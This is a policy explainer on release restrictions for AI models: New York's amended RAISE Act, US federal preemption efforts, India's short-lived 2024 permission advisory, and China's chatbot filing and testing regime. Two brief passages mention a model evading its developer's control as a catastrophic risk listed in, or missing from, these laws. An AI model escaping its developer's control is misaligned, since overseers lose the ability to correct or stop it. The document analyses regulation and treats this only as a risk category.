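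A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in the next session. The version that Hochul signed therefore still contained the ban, and the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article and replaced it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original act was due to take effect around 19 March, ninety days after it became law, so the ban may formally have been in force for about a week. There is no sign that anybody tried to use it. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

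| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same, plus some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Condition for training | Security, safety protocol and ability to shut down | None | For large developers, a disclosure statement and a fee |
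| Release of an unsafe model | Prohibited | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended act keeps one prohibition. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, so a company can meet this condition even if its model is very dangerous.

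The act also fines large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model with certain capabilities, releasing one anyway violates the act. In that case the state enforces a conditional ban, but the company sets the condition and may change it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days.

The amended act recognises more kinds of danger than the old text did, but requires developers to do less about them. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and it adds a model that evades its developer's control to the list of dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also notes that the amended act no longer includes the "probable consequence" test.

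### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Government testers would try to break the models' safeguards. According to Biometric Update, a developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, even as open source, and would pay at least $1 million a day for violations. Because the ban applies only to developers that do not comply, one that took part fully could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests. The bill has not become law.

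### Does 10^26 operations still identify the most dangerous models?

A developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, but that amount works as a measure of danger only as long as the most capable models also take the most computation to train.

That assumption now looks weak. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computation to the recent growth in capabilities, and that outside estimates of the company's training runs were usually too high.

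If Kaplan's count included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as New York's amended law does, most of those releases fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, and Anthropic would not have to publish transparency reports for them. Many would also have fallen outside the original ban. It might have covered a few through its clause on distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output), which applied when the computation for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. The amended definition has no such clause.

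The cost condition has a similar weakness. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs roughly 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour of realistic use. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, so SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds were roughly equivalent when legislators wrote them. As chips improve, a developer can exceed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and fall outside the definition. New York avoided this problem by dropping the cost condition.

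SB 1047's drafters expected its computing threshold to go out of date, so they required a state agency to revise it every year from 2027. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, so cheaper models would have stayed exempt whatever threshold it chose. New York's statute fixes the threshold at 10^26 operations. Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and it remains a reasonable way to find the companies that deserve attention, but a poor way to decide which of their models need a safety test.

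### The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

While New York's legislators were working on the RAISE Act, Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state laws of this kind, that is, to override them with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred state and local governments from enforcing their own regulations on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The bill exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. States could not have enforced rules written for frontier models, such as New York's ban on unsafe releases, until 2035.

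Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws wanted to spare companies from following fifty different sets of rules, which they feared would slow American developers in the race with China. President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce backed a moratorium, according to S&P Global (2025), which also reported an estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion. The estimate came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, and any such figure depends on guesses about laws that states have not yet written.

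In *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, the RAISE Act's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), replied that nobody can declare AI safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade. The patchwork argument is a good one for a single national standard, but the House bill would have removed the state rules and put nothing in their place.

In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, partly because budget bills may contain only provisions that affect the budget. He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support within days. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition was weaker than that margin implies, because even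 Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

#### Preemption since July 2025

House Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill. Alvarez (2025), a critic of the moratorium at the Center for American Progress, wrote that Trump endorsed the effort on social media a day after it was reported. It failed within weeks, and Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) counted it as the White House's second major defeat on the issue that year. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed both failures on the lack of a meaningful federal standard offered in return.

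Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits, pressure over federal funds and a request for new legislation. The White House sent Congress a framework on 20 March 2026 and, according to Proskauer, asked for a law by the end of the year. The framework would override state laws on developers' liability and create no new regulator, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported.

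Later proposals offered more in exchange for preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years rather than ten. A safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

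By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that combined preemption with the kind of release ban that California and New York had given up. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The power to block releases would be stronger than any in SB 1047, because officials could use it without first persuading a judge.

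The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cruz, who was leading the talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said at the end of September that they had not agreed on a text. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Congress appears to have passed neither preemption nor a release ban by early December 2026, which leaves the laws in California and New York in place.

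## Why did India require permission for untested models and drop the rule in two weeks?

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent internet companies a two-page letter saying that they needed the government's "explicit permission" to offer untested or unreliable AI models to people in India. The government was trying to assume, without a statute, a power over releases like the one that American senators discussed in 2026. It dropped the demand on 15 March. There is no sign that any company applied for permission in between.

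### From "no regulation" to the Gemini row

In April 2023 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", according to Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*. But in May he said it was considering a framework for platforms such as ChatGPT, which would cover biased algorithms and copyright (Times of India's *India for international framework to regulate AI platforms like ChatGPT* (2023)). In December the ministry sent companies an advisory about deepfakes, and in February 2024 the deputy IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, promised draft AI rules by June or July, the business news site Inc42 reported. The government was therefore planning some kind of regulation, but none of these announcements appears to have mentioned requiring permission before release.

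On 23 February Chandrasekhar reacted to a journalist's screenshot of Google's chatbot, Gemini, answering whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini said some people accused Modi of policies characterised as fascist, but it gave no clear answer to a similar question about Donald Trump or Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Chandrasekhar called the responses "direct violations" of India's rules for internet intermediaries and of several provisions of the criminal code, according to NewsDrum's *Netizens allege bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi*.

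Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics, according to a statement quoted in Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*. Cyprus Mail's *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing unreliable AI tools* (2024) reported Chandrasekhar's reply that "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law".

A week later, the ministry used "unreliable" as one of its two descriptions of models that needed permission. The advisory also had a clause on elections, and voting in the general election was due to start seven weeks later, on 19 April. The ministry did not mention Gemini. It wrote only that companies were neglecting their existing duties, but the wording and timing make it very likely that the row over Gemini shaped the advisory.

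### The two advisories

MeitY's 1 March advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), required permission for both the "use" of an "under-testing / unreliable" model and its "availability to the users on Indian Internet". The text did not limit this requirement to new launches, although press reports described it that way. Every large language model makes factual errors, so the clause, read literally, required ChatGPT and Gemini to get permission immediately to stay online.

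| | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Untested or unreliable models | Government permission and a warning label | Warning label only |
| Consent pop-up | Companies "may" use one to warn users of errors | The same, or an equivalent |
| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | None |
| Bias and elections | Services must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the electoral process | Unchanged |
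| Unlawful content | AI tools must not let users share what the IT Act or the 2021 rules forbid | Extended to what any other law forbids |
| Possible deepfakes and misinformation | A label or permanent metadata to trace the tool and the first creator | Also to trace anyone who alters the material |
| Start of compliance | Immediate | Immediate |

The second advisory replaced the first completely. Companies' reports had been due on 16 March, according to Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*, so the ministry cancelled them one day before the deadline.

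The revised advisory kept most of the first one's text, and the law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) lists several places where it was broader. The labelling duty also remained vague. IPRMENTLAW (2024), an Indian media law site, doubted that any AI company could guarantee reliable output, which would mean that every chatbot needed a label. It was unsure whether the small print ChatGPT already displayed would count as one.

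### Could an advisory create a licensing duty?

India almost certainly could not legally require permission for untested models. The Information Technology Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries", companies that store or transmit other people's material, from liability for that material. In return, they must exercise due diligence, which the ministry defined in rules issued in 2021. Rule 3(1)(b), which Chandrasekhar cited against Google, requires them to make reasonable efforts to stop users from sharing content including obscenity, misinformation and threats to the unity of India. An intermediary that fails to do so loses its protection, known as safe harbour, and can face prosecution over what its users post.

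That arrangement does not let the ministry license software. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, a lawyer's commentary on both advisories, called the permission clause arguably an overreach for this reason. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, pointed out that advisories have no statutory force in India and merely explain existing duties. Vaishnaw also said on 4 March that the advisory was not binding, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024).

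Tripathy warned that a company that ignored the advisory might still breach the due diligence rules, which are binding. This warning is fair for the clauses that restated Rule 3, such as the one on unlawful content, but it doesn't apply to the permission clause, because no rule required permission.

It was also unclear whether a chatbot is an intermediary. Facebook hosts posts that its users write, but Google's own model writes Gemini's answers. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, observed that the 2021 rules do not explicitly include AI models, although Tripathy assumed that the rules applied to ChatGPT. If a chatbot is not an intermediary, the ministry could not require the chatbot's owner to carry out an intermediary's due diligence. The owner would probably have no safe harbour either, and might be directly liable for what the model produced.

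#### Whom did it cover?

The ministry addressed both advisories to "all intermediaries / platforms", and Indian law does not define "platform". On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the first advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups. Vaishnaw said the same day that it was aimed at large social media companies. The 2021 rules have a separate category for social media intermediaries with at least five million registered users in India.

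The distribution list was consistent with the ministers' account. Inc42 counted eight recipients, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and the Indian social network ShareChat. Two Indian AI developers, Sarvam AI and Krutrim, did not receive the advisory. But the ministry never wrote the exemption into either advisory, and a minister's post on X cannot amend an official document. Tripathy advised all intermediaries, large or small, to follow the second advisory until the ministry issued a formal clarification.

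Krutrim's chatbot had also produced errors and fabrications soon after its launch, but the Internet Governance Project noted that these attracted much less attention than Gemini's answer. It argued that a test based on size could hurt competition without reducing the harm. The ministers had some reason to focus on large services, which can mislead more voters, but that focus did not fit a rule supposedly about untested software.

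### What critics objected to

Founders and investors mainly feared the cost and delay. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", and the founder of Kissan AI, which makes a farming assistant, found it demotivating. Others complained that only very large companies could afford the testing and approval process. Martin Casado of the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that India would lose if its regulations kept it from leading in computer science (Republic World (2024)). Some critics compared the advisory to the "licence raj", the system of permits that restricted Indian businesses until the reforms of the 1990s.

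The exemption for start-ups addressed part of this complaint, but a small company that built its product on Google's or OpenAI's model would still have depended on permission for that model.

Lawyers and researchers were more concerned about how the government might use the power. Sinha wrote that nobody could meaningfully comply with a rule about "undertested" and "unreliable" AI because neither word had a legal or scientific definition. He also counted 17 court petitions against the 2021 rules and thought the government should settle them before extending the rules to AI. The Internet Governance Project feared that approvals would give officials strategic control over AI just before an election. IPRMENTLAW asked whether even an accurate fact about a political leader might "threaten the electoral process".

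Exempting start-ups did not address these objections. The most popular chatbots still needed permission from a ministry that had just objected to a chatbot's answer about the prime minister.

Chandrasekhar defended the permission requirement as a kind of insurance. He argued that companies were already liable under IT and criminal law if their experimental products caused harm, so their best protection was to label those products, get users' consent and, if they were major platforms, ask the government for permission first. Sinha asked which law allowed the ministry to protect a company that was breaking other laws, and why start-ups should not get the same protection. Chandrasekhar did not identify such a law, and without one a company could hardly have relied on the ministry's permission in court.

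He also gave a second justification, which fits badly with the first. He said the notice was "signalling that this is the future" of regulation, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *India Reverses AI Stance, Requires Government Approval For Model Launches*. Founders who believed him had good reason to object even if the advisory did not bind them.

### Why did the ministry withdraw the permission rule?

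The ministry does not seem to have given a reason, so the explanations rest on timing and on what it changed.

Industry pressure is the best-supported explanation for the reversal, though all the evidence is circumstantial. Founders and investors began criticizing the advisory within days, and ministers were narrowing it by 4 March. The revised advisory dropped the permission and status report requirements, which would have taken companies the most time. According to Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches*, TechCrunch connected the reversal with the criticism, and AZB & Partners thought industry concerns were "presumably" the cause.

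The weak legal basis probably mattered less. No court had ruled on the advisory, and the ministry reissued most of it two weeks later without citing any firmer authority. Legal doubts may have made the permission clause harder to defend than the others, since it had the least basis in the 2021 rules.

The lack of definitions for "under-tested" and "unreliable" cannot explain the withdrawal, because the second advisory also uses both terms without defining them. The terms did become less harmful, because a company unsure whether its model is reliable can add a label, whereas under the first advisory it would have had to wait for official permission.

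A more convincing explanation is that the government had no system for granting permission, although no official is on record giving this reason. Tripathy found no testing standard, no recognised laboratories, no list of the information applicants had to supply and no approval procedure. China, by contrast, already had a filing system and officials to run it. If the large platforms had all applied in March 2024, the ministry would have had to invent a procedure during an election campaign or leave them waiting.

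Parts of the government may also have disagreed about the rule. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study based partly on 17 anonymous interviews, cites an official who said that the first advisory came from another agency's influence and was not the ministry's own idea. Officials have a motive to disown an unpopular measure, and Chandrasekhar had defended this one energetically in public. Still, the claim, if true, would help explain why a ministry that generally preferred light regulation required permission and then dropped the requirement so easily.

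In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan interpreted the episode more favourably, as a sign of the government's agility. The quick correction did limit the damage. But the objections were predictable, and a short consultation in February would have revealed them before the ministry told companies to comply immediately.

### India's position since 2024

The government has not revived the permission rule. The second advisory was still in force in November 2024, according to Mohanty and Sahu. The next month, Vaishnaw was asked whether he planned an AI law. His written answer, MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), relied on the 2021 rules and the threat of losing safe harbour. A few days later, he told the lower house that the government was "open to the idea" of a new law but that the law would need a "lot of consensus" (The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology*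 (2024)). In early 2025, the finance ministry banned AI tools on office devices, but only for its own staff.

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (November 2025) moved further away from requiring approval before release. The drafting committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now and should regulate the applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". An AI Safety Institute is to run tests and draft standards, but sector regulators remain responsible for enforcement, and developers do not need clearance from the institute. The committee also recommended updating the legal categories for digital platforms to fit AI companies, which would address one of the main uncertainties of March 2024.

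Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, has said that the *India AI Governance Guidelines* do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems. But the guidelines rely largely on voluntary measures, and the government's summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), acknowledges that voluntary frameworks cannot be legally enforced. The committee left room for some of these measures to become mandatory as the industry matures.

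India has been much more willing to regulate what AI produces. According to PIB, the government's press office, new IT rules in 2026 cover AI-generated content and deepfakes and set shorter deadlines for removing harmful material. The government then drafted a second set of amendments, and the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* (2026) warned that such measures could undermine trust in digital services unless they had adequate legal safeguards and transparency. A company can release a new model in India without the ministry's permission, but it faces growing obligations over the text, images and video that people make with it.

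## How did China keep chatbots from the public until they were approved?

Since August 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has required companies to file most public chatbots with it before release, and it accepts a filing only once it is satisfied with the chatbot. India had no agency with such a procedure in March 2024. Before August 2023, Chinese officials seem to have relied on private instructions to the largest companies.

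### The first months of 2023

Yuanyu Intelligence, a start-up in Hangzhou, released a chatbot called ChatYuan on the messaging app WeChat in early February 2023, but it went offline within days. Users saw a notice that the service had stopped over suspected but unspecified violations of laws, regulations and policies. Press reports pointed to screenshots in which ChatYuan called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression and gave a gloomy account of the Chinese economy. No regulator published an order, so it is unclear who decided to take the chatbot offline.

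OpenAI's regional block and the state's internet filters already made ChatGPT hard to reach from mainland China, but some small programs inside WeChat passed users' questions to it. On 22 February Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, even through third parties. Technology companies would also have to report to regulators before launching similar services. Nikkei's sources attributed the restrictions to alarm about uncensored answers.

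The government does not appear to have published the instruction or given a reason for it. The closest thing to an official explanation was a social media warning from the state newspaper China Daily that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation.

A duty to report is weaker on paper than a duty to get approval, but few Chinese internet companies would launch a product after regulators had objected to it. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March but opened it only to invited testers and business customers. From February until the end of August, Chinese developers had working chatbots but no settled way to get them cleared for the public. This was the closest China came to a moratorium in the ordinary sense, although nobody announced one.

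### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final version, *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), was considerably milder than the draft. It appeared on 13 July and took effect on 15 August.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
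|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in mainland China | Only services to the mainland public; research and internal use exempt |
| Assessment and filing | All services, before they open to the public | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
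| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change to the data rule mattered most for developers. The draft required them to guarantee that their training data was true, which a company that trains on billions of web pages cannot do. A strict regulator could therefore have used the draft against any large language model. The final rule requires companies to try to make the data accurate, and they can document that effort.

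Because research and internal use are exempt, the rules do not cover most training. A laboratory may build a model of any size and let its own staff use it without filing anything, as long as it does not serve the mainland public. Article 7 does regulate training data, but only for providers that offer services to the public. They must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information unless another legal ground applies. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter, by contrast, wanted to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4.

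Chinese companies and legal scholars pressed for these changes during the consultation, arguing that nobody could meet the accuracy requirements and that the draft would hold back an industry already behind its American rivals. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, helped their case in late April by calling for attention to the development of general-purpose AI as well as to its risks. The CAC had published the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the state planning commission and the science ministry, joined it in issuing the final text. Their involvement suggests that officials responsible for economic growth had gained a say, although the government did not publish the negotiations.

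The content rules remained almost unchanged. Article 4 still requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines social stability.

### How a chatbot gets approved

#### Who has to file

Article 17 covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase comes from older internet rules, and regulators apply it more broadly than its wording suggests, to practically every chatbot or image generator that the public can use. The best account of how the system works is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Some of the lawyers thought officials also applied the requirement to certain products meant only for businesses.

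A company that builds its product on another company's filed model only has to register with the regulator's local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Every live product must also display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

#### Two filings

Developers that build their own models make an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a separate generative AI filing with its provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, describe both procedures in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

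The CAC introduced the algorithm filing in 2022 for software that recommends videos and news. Companies could complete it up to ten working days after launch, and it remains largely a formality. The Interim Measures mention only this older procedure and a security assessment. Officials developed the much harder generative AI filing in practice. As a lawyer quoted in Bit Wise put it, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

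For the generative AI filing, the company submits a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts so the authorities can try the model before release. If they dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and submits it again, sometimes several times.

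The lawyers disagreed about who does the testing. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, others said these offices only forward the paperwork to Beijing, and a few said the CAC hires outside testers. Practice may differ between provinces. Acceptance is still a national matter, since the central CAC publishes the consolidated list of filed services.

#### The test questions

Since 1 November 2025, a national standard has described what the company's own assessment should contain. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) builds on a technical document of February 2024 and lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern violations of socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest concern commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers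 in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company first writes at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out all 31 risks, including at least 50 for each type of political or discriminatory content. Testers pick at least 1,000 of them and read the model's answers, at least 90 per cent of which must be free of every listed risk. The answers must also meet the 90 per cent threshold in a separate check with keywords or classification software.

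Testers check refusals with two further sets of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. They draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones.

The test for permitted questions prevents a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything that sounds political. The standard requires the permitted set to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so the chatbot has to discuss these subjects in acceptable terms.

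Before collecting training text from a website or other source, the company checks a random sample and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly.

These thresholds are less strict than they appear, because the standard is only recommended and its appendix on testing is marked as reference material. In a note on the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so they had some influence over how they would be tested. Still, a company that ignores the thresholds has to persuade officials in some other way, so meeting the thresholds is probably the safest course.

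Unlike the American bills of 2024 and 2025, the list of risks does not mention help with biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or a model that escapes its developer's control. Some of its broader headings, such as endangering national security, could cover these dangers, but a company can fill its question bank without testing for any of them.

#### Launching without filing

Under Article 21, companies that break the rules face the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws set no penalty, the authorities may issue a warning, criticise the company publicly and order it to correct the fault by a deadline. They can order it to suspend the service if it refuses or if the case is serious. For services offered from abroad, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking them.

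Regulators have also used enforcement campaigns. The law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* update for November and December 2025 describes a special enforcement action by the Shanghai office to make generative AI companies comply with the rules. At the national level, the CAC focused on impersonation of public figures and missing labels on AI-generated material.

### From eight approved models to more than a thousand services

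The first approvals came on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the rules took effect, so officials must have started examining the models well before 15 August. *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, counts eight models in this first batch, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot. MERICS blames heavy regulation for the country's late start. Regulation did delay Ernie Bot's public release by more than five months, but Baidu had no chatbot to show until March 2023, so part of the lag behind ChatGPT was technical.

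Approvals were slow at first. The list of approved services had 64 entries by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). DeepSeek was among the 346 services on the list in CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025), so it was approved in China while other governments were restricting it that spring.

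The regulator then added services faster. It added 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and almost 500 in the first ten months of 2026. The total had reached 988 by 30 June, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The newest count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

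| Date | Services filed | Applications registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | Cui |
| August 2024 | 188 | – | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | – | Cui |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | – | CGTN |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | TMTPost |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

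These figures count services, and one company may file several. They also leave out services still waiting, because the CAC publishes only acceptances. The news site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 large models and that about 45 per cent of them had completed the process. Regulators had not necessarily turned down the rest. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise points out that some of those institutions may never have wanted to offer a public service.

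### A ban lifted case by case, or ordinary licensing?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether the system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers' observations that many companies now only register their security assessments with local offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators had made registration work "more like a licensing regime" by not accepting registrations until they were satisfied.

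The wording of the law supports Zhang's view. Chinese administrative law distinguishes a filing, which informs the authorities, from a licence, which gives permission, and Article 23 mentions licences only as an additional requirement for services that need one under other laws. But the evidence about practice supports Sheehan, because officials get access to a chatbot before the public does and can keep it offline by asking for another round of changes. A company that needs officials' acceptance before it can launch is in the same position as a licence applicant, even if the process is called a filing.

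Licensing systems usually give applicants published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal a refusal. In August 2023, China's system for chatbots had none of these. One lawyer interviewed for ChinaTalk explained that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Without a refusal, however, the company has no decision to challenge and may wait a long time for approval.

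The arrangement has come to look more like ordinary licensing. Companies have had published test criteria since February 2024. Products built on a filed model need only local registration, and acceptances every two months now outnumber those in all of 2023. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process" and reduce companies' costs. A lawyer had told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of applications and was considering reserving the full examination for riskier models.

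It is therefore fair to describe the 2023 policy as "a ban lifted case by case," when a handful of companies waited for officials to decide. By 2026 most Chinese developers faced a licensing requirement they could expect to meet, and the restriction had shifted from whether chatbots could exist to what they could say. The regulator continues to supervise companies after approval and launch, staying in contact with them much as it does with social media platforms. The standard also calls for a new internal assessment after every important update.

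The approval requirement mainly affects products for the general public. Companies can avoid some of the burden by selling to businesses or by launching abroad while they wait for a decision at home.

### What remains closed to foreign models

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who serves the mainland public and do not exclude foreign companies by name, though Article 23 requires foreign investors to follow the rules on foreign investment. In practice, entering the market has been very difficult for foreign companies. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by 9to5Mac, that they faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local partners. The official said device makers that used an already approved Chinese model could expect a "simple and straightforward approval process".

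Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in the United States in October 2024. For China, it trained a separate model with Alibaba's support, according to AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026). The Beijing News' *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reported that on 15 July 2026 the CAC announced the filing of seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence.

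Three months later Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, confirmed the approval and said a test version would follow in October. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) lists translation, writing tools and image editing among the first features. The new AI version of the assistant Siri, the feature closest to a chatbot, was not included. The filing number contains the digits 20250616. Such digits in Chinese companies' filing numbers appear to be dates. If these are too, Apple's case had been open since June 2025, thirteen months before the announcement.

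According to Reuters, the deal could make Apple the first foreign company to run its own proprietary model in China. The change is real but limited, because Apple built the model for the Chinese market with a Chinese partner and plans to combine it with technology from Alibaba and Baidu. No American company has won approval in China for the general-purpose chatbot it sells elsewhere.

*Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026) attributes the unavailability of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude in China to the filing requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic also block access from China themselves, though some people on the mainland use ChatGPT anyway. To complete the filing, OpenAI would presumably have to train the model to pass the questions about socialist values.

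### The pause during the university entrance exam

Chinese companies have also imposed a much shorter restriction during the gaokao, the exam that largely decides who gets into which Chinese university. More than 13 million people sat it from 7 to 10 June 2025. Bloomberg reported that several of the country's most popular chatbots had stopped helping with photographed exam questions. Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi switched off image recognition during exam hours, while Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao kept it but refused to deal with exam papers. Users who asked why were told that the function was unavailable to keep the exam fair. The companies restored the feature after the exam and suspended it again in June 2026.

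No authority appears to have published an order for either year, and the companies did not say they had received one. The evidence for a private instruction is circumstantial. Competitors withdrew the same feature at the same time, some with almost the same explanation, and the reported instructions of February 2023 had also reached companies without public notice.

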